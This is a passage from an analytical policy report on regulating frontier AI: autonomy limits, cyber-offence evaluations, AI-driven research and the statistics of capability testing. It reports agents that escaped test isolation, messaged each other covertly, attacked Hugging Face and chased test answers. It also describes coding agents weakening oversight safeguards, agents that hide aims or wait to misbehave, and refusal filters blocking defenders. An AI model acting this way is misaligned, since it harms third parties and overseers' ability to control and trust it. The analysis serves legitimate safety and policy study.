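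A narrower rule might prohibit only training for very long-term rewards. An agent rewarded for a company's profit over ten years has a reason to plan years ahead, while a coding assistant rewarded at the end of a six-hour task has no obvious reason to do so. The rule would not affect most assistants, and because developers choose these rewards deliberately, an inspector could look for them in the training records. However, it would rule out some products that people want, such as an agent that runs a business, and it would fail if a model trained on many short tasks came to pursue longer goals.

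### Regulating how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes limiting how far an agent may act without a person instead of assessing what it can do. He shares Cohen and colleagues' fear that an agent good at planning would seek control of its surroundings, but argues that training compute is the wrong measure for such agents because much of their reasoning comes from computation they do while working.

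Counting that later computation would not help much. Osogami gives several reasons:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with it than with training compute.
- Several people may run the same agent at once, which raises the chance that one copy will find a dangerous shortcut.
- An agent can store its results for another to use, so nobody can say where one run ends.
- Some agents keep learning as they work, which blurs the line between training and use.

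Actions are easier to observe because a developer knows what kinds its agent can take, such as sending an email or running a command, and the software can record each one. Osogami assumes that developers can find and remove the individual actions that are harmful in normal circumstances. The danger then lies in long sequences, because nobody can be confident about the effect of thousands or millions of actions that the agent has chosen to work together.

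The simplest version of the rule extends the limit one step at a time. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, then sequences of T actions also count as low-risk, and the agent may take T actions in a row by itself. More generally, a new sequence is acceptable if it is similar enough to ones with a good record. Regulators wouldn't have to measure planning ability, guess the agent's goals, or know the state of the world around it. Earlier proposals for low-impact AI require knowing that state, which nobody can fully observe outside a laboratory.

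The weakest assumption is that single actions are harmless. An email to a colleague is harmless, but an email can also send out a stolen password. One command can start a program that carries out a million steps, so an agent could stay under almost any limit if the regulator counted commands. A workable rule would have to count everything the agent's commands cause, which is much harder to define.

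Experience also accumulates slowly. If 1,000 independent runs end without serious harm, a regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would cause it. That may be good enough for an accident in which a company loses some data, but it is far too high a risk for a catastrophe. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without serious harm. Even those would not help against an agent that behaves well until a chosen date, a possibility Osogami raises. The proposal therefore has some of the same problem that led Cohen and colleagues to give up on tests.

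But it deals better with useful assistants, because it lets them plan as far ahead as they like and limits only how much of the plan they carry out before a person looks. The time spent on reviews depends on the limit. Suppose the assistant moving the hospital takes 30,000 actions, and a person has to approve its work after every 100. At two minutes each, the 300 approvals would take ten hours, which seems reasonable for a project that lasts months. With a limit of ten actions, there would be 3,000 approvals taking a hundred hours, and whoever was in charge would probably stop reading and click "approve".

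Even a supervisor who reads carefully may miss the danger. Good plans often contain steps whose purpose becomes clear only later, and an agent hiding its aims could make each batch of 100 actions look routine. Approval works best when the supervisor can also see the plan and has a way to check it independently.

The limit on autonomy does almost nothing to stop a malicious user with an obedient model. A gang attacking a power company would approve every step, and it could remove the limit from a model whose weights it had downloaded. A ban on building models that plan well would also protect against the gang, if governments could enforce it. Limits on autonomy mainly address the risk that a model acts against the people it works for, so they are a poor substitute for controls on who can use models that plan well.

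## Code writing: cyberattack and automated AI research

Regulators worry about programming skill because it helps people break into computers and helps companies build stronger AI. A developer can't simply leave out the skills these uses require, because ordinary programming requires them too. A programmer who fixes a crash in a payroll system reads the code, guesses where it goes wrong and tests the guess, and a thief looking for a way into the same system does much the same. AI models are themselves software, so a model that writes good code can help write its successor.

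Models' hacking ability has also become dangerous sooner than most of their other abilities. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives two reasons: developers can check automatically whether code works, which makes it easy to train models to code, and a cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, where models can already act. A model that has written a working exploit already has most of what it needs to use it, whereas AI-written propaganda still has to reach an audience and instructions for growing a virus still require a laboratory.

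CSIS wants testers to measure the "distance to harm", meaning whatever still separates a particular attacker from a particular result. The same test score can mean very different levels of danger depending on who uses the model. An intelligence service with its own skilled hackers might only work faster with a coding model, while a gang that can do everything needed to attack a power company except write the exploit would gain the one skill it lacks.

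### From exam questions to whole networks

Testers measure hacking ability in four main ways, which get steadily closer to a real attack.

| Test | What success shows | Room left for improvement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows the ideas and vocabulary of computer security | Very little |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | It can use one skill at a time on a problem built to be solved | Some, on the hardest puzzles |
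| Exploits for flaws in real software | It can turn a flaw into a working attack | A lot |
| Simulated networks | It can join many steps into a complete intrusion | None for two OpenAI models on AISI's hardest network |

Knowledge questions are cheap to run, but a model can answer them correctly without being able to carry out the tasks they cover. Leading models now answer them so well that their scores barely differ. The questions are still useful for ruling out weak models.

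In a capture-the-flag puzzle, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could solve the expert tasks before April 2025. AISI later reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. In the comparison that Digital Watch describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score differed by more than four points between the two reports, so GPT-5.5's lead of under three points is weak evidence that it is the stronger model.

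Tests on real software are harder than puzzles, which always contain a flaw to find and test skills one at a time. The best models wrote full exploits for about half of the 41 Chrome flaws that the British and American testing bodies used in July. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, uses 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This kind of test comes closest to the threshold in the power-company example, and it can still distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

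Simulated networks, which testers call *cyber ranges*, also measure whether a model can keep an attack going. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network. No model had yet completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system and is the closest match here to the power company. In AISI's May tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The model's name had not changed, so a regulator who tested each named model once would have missed the improvement.

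Both of those networks were easy targets in some ways. The model started with access, nobody defended the network, and AISI did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately add a way in.

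On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models found routes that the designers had not planted, which answers the objection that ranges only test whether a model can follow planted ones. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what someone who stole the weights could do with them. An ordinary customer could do less. Neither Claude Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest range. But AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, so these results don't show whether OpenAI's models are better at hacking than Anthropic's Fable models.

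### What a developer can conclude from the scores

A company that wants to publish a model's weights has to judge from scores like these how much attackers would gain. The AI developer Reflection faced this problem in November 2026 with Beam, a model built for coding and working as an agent. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. By the usual formula, pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, and reinforcement learning added more.

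Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the company's own tests of cyber offence and an independent evaluation by Irregular. Direct tests are the natural place to start because they show how far the model gets before it fails, which the developer can compare with the step in the threat model where most attackers get stuck.

A further step is to compare Beam with what attackers can already download. Reflection describes Beam as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2, which had been public for months. If Beam's hacking ability matches its general ability, a criminal gains little by downloading it. But Reflection trained Beam heavily on software engineering and on operating a computer by typed commands, so it could easily be better at hacking than its general ability suggests. The comparison therefore can't replace the direct tests.

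Refusals can't do much to limit the risk from a model whose weights are published. Reflection found that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train that behaviour away. Even with the refusals in place, someone who tried ten times would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt were independent.

Further training could make Beam better at hacking than when Irregular tested it. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks and found that the model was still improving, "with no sign of a plateau". Few criminals could pay for a run of that size, but a government could, and a small run aimed only at hacking might be enough. The claim of limited risk is therefore strongest for attackers who use the model without modifying it, and it needs revising when better tools or cheap retraining methods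 appear.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure the most they could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models broke into parts of the company's research systems, reached the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and took some private data.

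The agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) were looking for the answers to a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible. They left messages where other agents could find them, shared discoveries and divided up the work, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

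Much of the attack was pointless even as cheating, because most of the agents had already found the answer that OpenAI's scoring required. They had read online about a stricter version of the scoring, wrongly assumed it applied to them, and carried on for days without improving their scores. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but did it anyway.

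The incident is good evidence that results from simulated networks carry over to real ones. OpenAI (2026) drew the same conclusion in its first statement and added that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Unlike the older ranges, Hugging Face had a security team, which detected and stopped the attack, but by then the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Even a well-staffed company may therefore not catch such an attack early.

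This happened because the agents had the skill to write exploits, the persistence to keep looking for a way around each obstacle, and a readiness to cheat. If they had lacked either the skill or the persistence, they would have stayed where OpenAI put them. Skill and persistence are capabilities, while readiness to cheat is a propensity, so a developer can make a repeat less likely without making the model a worse programmer. It can isolate the models better, watch them more closely, or train them to give up, but all of these measures have to keep working as the model's coding skill improves.

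The incident also shows why many people want somebody other than the developer to judge the risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the damage and let the tests resume, and within days the agents were in contact again.

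The attack fits the cyberattack clause in California's SB 53, but the statute's definition of catastrophic risk also requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its products or customer data. The attack would have counted as a near miss at most under a law limited to harm on the statute's scale, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

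In a smaller incident at AISI, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test, beyond anything their task required. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute gave them this access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. Testers now have to balance realism against safety, because a model with all of an attacker's tools can use them to harm people.

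### AI that helps to build AI

Much of building an AI model is programming. Researchers write the code for a new training method, write tests to evaluate it, run experiments, look for faults while a model trains, and add whatever worked to the next large run. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from coding agents for every day of human work.

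In November, the company published a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a research task without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
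| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Either rate alone would give a badly misleading picture of how much of OpenAI's research a model can do.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Researchers who trust the agents more may assign them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which tasks the agents do well and assigned more of those, which would exaggerate it.

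### Why faster coding is not the same as faster research

How much an agent with a 46% success rate speeds up research depends on how long it takes to describe the tasks and check the results. If a researcher has 100 tasks that would each take her three hours, doing them all herself takes 300 hours. If she gives them all to the agent, it completes 46, and she does the other 54 herself in 162 hours. Describing and checking at 45 minutes per task adds 75 hours, for a total of 237, so she finishes about 1.3 times as fast. She would finish almost twice as fast if describing and checking took no time. If they took an hour and a half per task, she would need 312 hours, 12 more than without the agent.

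She would finish much sooner by choosing the tasks carefully. If all 100 were tasks that agents complete 79% of the time, the same calculation shows the work would take 138 hours, about 2.2 times as fast. She could also work on something else while several agents ran at once. The gain therefore depends as much on checking time and the choice of task as on the success rate, and a coding benchmark doesn't measure checking time or account for which tasks she chooses.

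Coding is also only part of research. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes ten times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement requires progress at five times the 2024 rate. By the same arithmetic, no model could speed up research that much while more than a fifth of the work still took as long as before.

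Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used similar reasoning to argue that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even the amount of useful code only up to a limit. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A team could get past the limit by substituting code for careful thought, for example by testing twenty ideas instead of debating which two to try. This works only while the team has enough computing power for the extra experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

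Deciding what to work on is the task agents do least. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning was still a tiny fraction in August. In the preceding six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results were worth pursuing. If making these choices is the slowest step, better coding will matter less and less. But if models learn to make them well, the formula's bottleneck disappears, and the speed-up could rise quickly without coding test scores showing much sign of it beforehand.

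Spending on agents is a poor substitute for measuring research output. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that such spending has recently been doubling at about that rate. But spending measures what goes into research. A team can double it by switching to a more expensive model or by letting agents run longer on tasks they will fail.

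Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is not much better. According to participants in a discussion started by the LessWrong user wunan, Anthropic reported in a system card, the safety document published with a new model, that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Its heaviest users gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in their own work. Some participants doubted this estimate because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

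METR (2026) raised the same problem in its review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. It concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. METR also thought that the company had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up well before full automation. The weakness of surveys matters more once the tests saturate, because a developer can no longer use a low score to show that a model is below the threshold and may have little other evidence.

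Asking researchers what they would give up to keep their agents is more revealing. In a hypothetical survey for OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep them. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents are worth about as much as a two-thirds increase in staff. These answers are still opinions, but people may think harder about losing colleagues than about guessing a multiple.

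OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also help safety by studying how to keep models under control. Its staff's recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. But automating research also puts agents in charge of code meant to restrain them. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards designed to flag bad behaviour by AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules.

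### Defenders need the same skill

One objection to restricting models that are good at hacking is that the people who protect computers need them too. A security team has to find flaws in its own software, work out which ones an intruder could use, and understand an attack while it is happening.

During the July attack, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial models to analyse what had happened, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence was full of attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model running on their own machines. According to The Record, the company complained that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were bound by one. With AI's help, the staff reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

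This is strong evidence against safeguards that judge a request only by its content. A log from a real attack looks very much like a request for help with one. By Reflection's figures, Beam answers only 81.5% of harmless requests. If 1% of 10,000 security questions came from criminals and the same rates applied, Beam would refuse 89 of the 100 criminal requests and 1,832 of the 9,900 honest ones, or about twenty honest requests for every criminal one. Beam would probably refuse fewer honest requests in real use, because tests of this kind often include harmless requests that look suspicious, but most of the requests it refused would still come from honest users.

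Developers can instead check who is asking. OpenAI has a "trusted access" programme that gives approved security teams its models with fewer restrictions, and it added Hugging Face after the attack. A company under attack can't wait days for approval, so this works best for those who enrol beforehand. Large banks will enrol, but a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of companies depend on may never hear of the programme.

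CSIS argues that policy should avoid over-restricting these models and ensure that defenders can use them before attackers do. But it also recommends controlled access to the most capable ones, so it disagrees with supporters of restriction mostly about how many defenders should get access and how soon. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, goes further and wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company hosts open models and would benefit from broad access, though its experience in July is strong evidence for his view.

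The best argument for limiting access is that it gives defenders a head start. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models take roughly four to seven months to catch up. Until they do, approved defenders can look for flaws with a better model than most attackers have.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly users install patches. Suppose defenders find and fix every serious flaw in a product at once, and half of the remaining users install the patch every *h* months. After *m* months, the share still exposed is 0.5^(m/h). With a five-month head start, about 3% of users would still be exposed if *h* is one month, which is plausible for a web browser that updates itself. About 75% would still be exposed if *h* is twelve months, as it might be for the equipment in a power station. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw, so users who are slow to install it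 could end up worse off than before.

AI systems already find more software flaws than they repair. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, they found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced repairs for 11. An attacker needs only one of the other seven. Over the longer term, defenders have some advantages because they own the source code and can search it before they sell the product, leaving attackers to find whatever they missed. That helps much more with new software than with the old systems that run a power station.

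Analysing logs and repairing code are mainly useful to defenders. Writing a working exploit is more useful to attackers, although defenders sometimes need one to prove that a flaw is serious. A sensible limit would therefore let almost anyone use a model to analyse an attack on their own systems, and would keep identity checks for writing exploits. Developers would need filters that can distinguish between these uses, which the filters that blocked Hugging Face could not do.

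Access limits can harm defenders without slowing attackers. A criminal who can't get an approved account may use a stolen one, or an open model a few months behind. An honest security team without approval has only the open model, so it is no better off than the criminal and possibly worse off. This is a stronger reason to approve defenders quickly and in large numbers than to drop the limits. Without limits, a power company with old equipment would immediately face attackers with better models, and it could not use those models to replace its switches any faster.

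## How far a capability test can be trusted

Tests are much better at showing that a coding model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. A regulator needs to know the former to limit access to the model and the latter to lift the limits. If a model writes a working exploit for a power station's control software and the testers can repeat the result, the model has the ability. If it fails, they know only that it didn't succeed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts they gave it. But developers mostly rely on these failures, because they want to show that a model is safe to release.

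### What a failed test rules out

Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 2% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will almost certainly see it fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

so an attacker who keeps trying will probably get the exploit.

If testers make 60 attempts and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 5%. At a true success rate of *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts this upper bound at about 3/n after *n* failures. At a rate of 5%, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

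The bound also applies only to the setup the testers used. A model that fails 60 times because it lacks one piece of information may succeed at once when a user supplies it.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that developers differ in how many attempts they allow a model. In one set of results, Anthropic gave its model 30 attempts at each task and counted a single success as a pass. A Google report on Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would pass about 10% of the time with 5 attempts and 45% of the time with 30. Readers also need the number of attempts to interpret a score of 0%, which could mean no successes in ten attempts or one in 300, rounded down.

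Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur studies tests that count harmful answers, but the arithmetic also works for tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the well-known AdvBench test, the regulator should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to about 44%.

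Better testers can help more than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would get a harmful answer 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. One failed attempt by this team to get a harmful answer is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful answers in the 0.1% case. A test report is therefore much more useful if it estimates how often the testers would have succeeded against a model that had the ability.

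### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model's score also depends on whether testers count its best attempt or require it to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between these last two scores was about 80 points.

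A test of a dangerous ability can measure whether a model succeeds at least once in many tries, how consistently it succeeds, or its average effect. A criminal looking for flaws in a downloaded program can throw away the failures, so one success in many tries is the right measure. An intruder in a defended network may get caught after one mistake, so a long attack depends more on consistency, as does any plan that has to stay secret for months. A manipulation campaign that contacts thousands of people depends on the average effect. A regulator should therefore choose the measure that fits the threat model, and a developer that reports only one measure may make its model look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

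### Sources of error

A model may score low only because the testers stopped too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) let models use more tokens than usual on difficult tests and submit any number of answers up to a very high cap.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | AISI's limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
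| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks done by typed commands) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, some of the usual limits clearly lower measured ability a good deal, while others have almost no effect. On 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so AISI had not found the most that any of them could do. Newer models generally achieved more with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate the ability of each new generation by more than the last.

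The gain from the extra tokens also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 15.5 points when the researchers told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. A hacker can often get such feedback just by running an exploit and seeing whether it works, while a propagandist usually has to wait much longer to find out whether a message has worked.

Users may also build better tools after the test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a coding test when testers did little to draw out its abilities and 62.2% when they did a lot. A developer who had tested it only the first way would have seen about half of what it could do. Further training can also improve a model after the test. Z.ai improved GLM's hacking within two months without building a new base model. Published research is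 an even less reliable guide to current abilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, which found that the typical paper's results were already well behind the frontier when the researchers ran their tests.

Leaked answers cause the opposite error, because a model that has seen them can score higher than its ability warrants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to their own test, so a high score would not have shown whether they could solve the tasks. Testers can reduce the risk by keeping questions secret; Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs.

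Tests also become less informative as models improve. To delay this, Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that a leading model could already answer. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 8% when the exam came out in early 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a score of 48.4% for Gemini 3, from later that year. Excluding the easier questions made the first scores artificially low, so the rise somewhat exaggerates progress. But the gap to a perfect score still shrank by almost half within about a year.

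Researchers call a test saturated when nearly every model passes it. A model that scores 98% on a test of precursor skills might be just short of the dangerous ability or far beyond it. Anthropic has reported that its tests of AI research ability are close to saturated.

The hardest error to measure is the difference between the test task and the real harm. Kaur compares this with medicine, where a trial may measure, for example, blood pressure instead of deaths. The trial is useful only if blood pressure predicts deaths in the patients who will take the drug. Persuasion trials measure opinion ratings instead of votes, and the effects on those ratings mostly faded within a year, so even a successful result is ambiguous, unlike a working exploit. Planning tests seem to overstate ability, since models that finish week-long software tasks still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

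Tests that consist only of questions may be especially misleading. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers poorly predict what it will do as an agent, because an agent receives different inputs, takes actions instead of describing them, and interacts with its surroundings. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

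### When a test can't rule an ability out

With so many sources of error, many results will be inconclusive. A developer could wait to add safeguards until a test shows that a model has the ability, but a more precautionary rule requires them unless the tests rule the ability out.

Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs ASL-3 if it reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not determined that it is far enough below one. Anthropic applied the second rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, having released all its earlier models under ASL-2. The threshold was for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did.

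Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says ASL-3 is meant to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. To prevent misuse, separate AI filters read users' requests and the model's replies and block a narrow class of weapons information. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These speed limits work because weights are so large. If a thief copied one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second, for example, the theft would take more than eleven days, which would give the company a good chance of noticing.

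Anthropic said it could remove or relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so a mistake would be fairly easy to correct. The filters added only moderately to computing costs. They might block some legitimate questions, but few honest users need step-by-step help with a chemical weapon.

The same precautionary rule would be much more disruptive for the three abilities covered here, because filters on hacking or persuasion would block far more honest requests. If models also score near the maximum on the tests, developers can't use the results to rule out these abilities, and the rule would require safeguards on every new model indefinitely. That may be acceptable for weapons, but for code it could mean identity checks for a large part of the software industry.

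Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about companies' incentive not to look for dangerous abilities. The precautionary rule weakens that incentive, since bad tests should leave the safeguards in place. But this works only if someone outside the company can judge whether it has really ruled the ability out.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Anthropic for announcing that it had "ruled out" a need for the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4 when its policy did not publicly define ASL-4. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define that level by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company was free to revise its policy, but the criticism is still good, because outsiders can't check whether a model falls short of a standard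 they can't read.

### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Some sceptics think that no test can establish safety, and for rare harms the arithmetic supports them. Kaur considers a test of 100,000 independent prompts, a generous upper limit on what testers can afford. If the harmful rate that worries them is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even a test that finds no harmful answers won't halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as high. If people then send the model ten million such prompts, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means about 100 harmful answers. Kaur claims only that current evidence can't rule out weapons risks this rare, not that any particular risk is. Kaur concludes that testers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger tests.

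Cohen and colleagues go further in objecting to tests of long-term planners, because an agent that waits for a chance to misbehave could pass a test of any size.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless. After thalidomide and other drugs that had seemed safe in small trials turned out to be harmful, regulators required bigger trials, planned in advance, and let companies claim only what the results could support. Similarly, if a model gives no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts, testers can reject a harmful-answer rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and many existing tests use more prompts.

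The sceptics' argument also applies only to clean results, where a test finds no dangerous ability. Finding one justifies a restriction even if the test was weak, provided that the testers can reproduce the result and it resembles the real harm. A law can therefore reasonably use test results to impose duties on a developer, but it should demand much stronger evidence before using them to remove duties.

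A result below the threshold can still be useful if regulators leave a buffer. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can score 60% on some coding test. Better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33% to 62.2%, so a model that scores 33% could already be able to pass the threshold. To allow for an error of that size, safeguards would have to start at about 30%. Such a wide buffer will restrict some harmless models. It also won't protect against a model that deliberately hides its ability, because nobody knows how much to add to its score.

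A developer has to decide how much risk it will accept before it can choose the size of a buffer, and companies are vague about this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' practices on every criterion would still have scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover only what the companies had written down, so their actual practice may be better or worse.

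### Who should run the tests

Developers can run the most thorough tests. They know how they trained the model, and they can switch off its refusals, train it further and test it before it is finished. But they also lose money if the result delays a release, and they usually decide how much to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare this to companies "checking their own homework", which has gone badly in other industries. They argue that publishing more wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some details are legitimately confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest.

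California's SB 53 leaves testing to developers but requires them to disclose evidence. A Carnegie Endowment report on the law, *Trust but Verify* (2026), supports this as a way to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules, which might otherwise come too early or too late. It adds that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Without them, officials would have to take most of the companies' claims on trust.

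Outside testers often get too little time and access to draw firm conclusions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- With *black-box* access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- With *grey-box* access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
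- With *white-box* access, they can examine the whole model and train it further.

Testers without white-box access may be unable to check how much dangerous ability a little extra training would add. Testers also need time to debug a test and run it again when they get a surprising result. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days.

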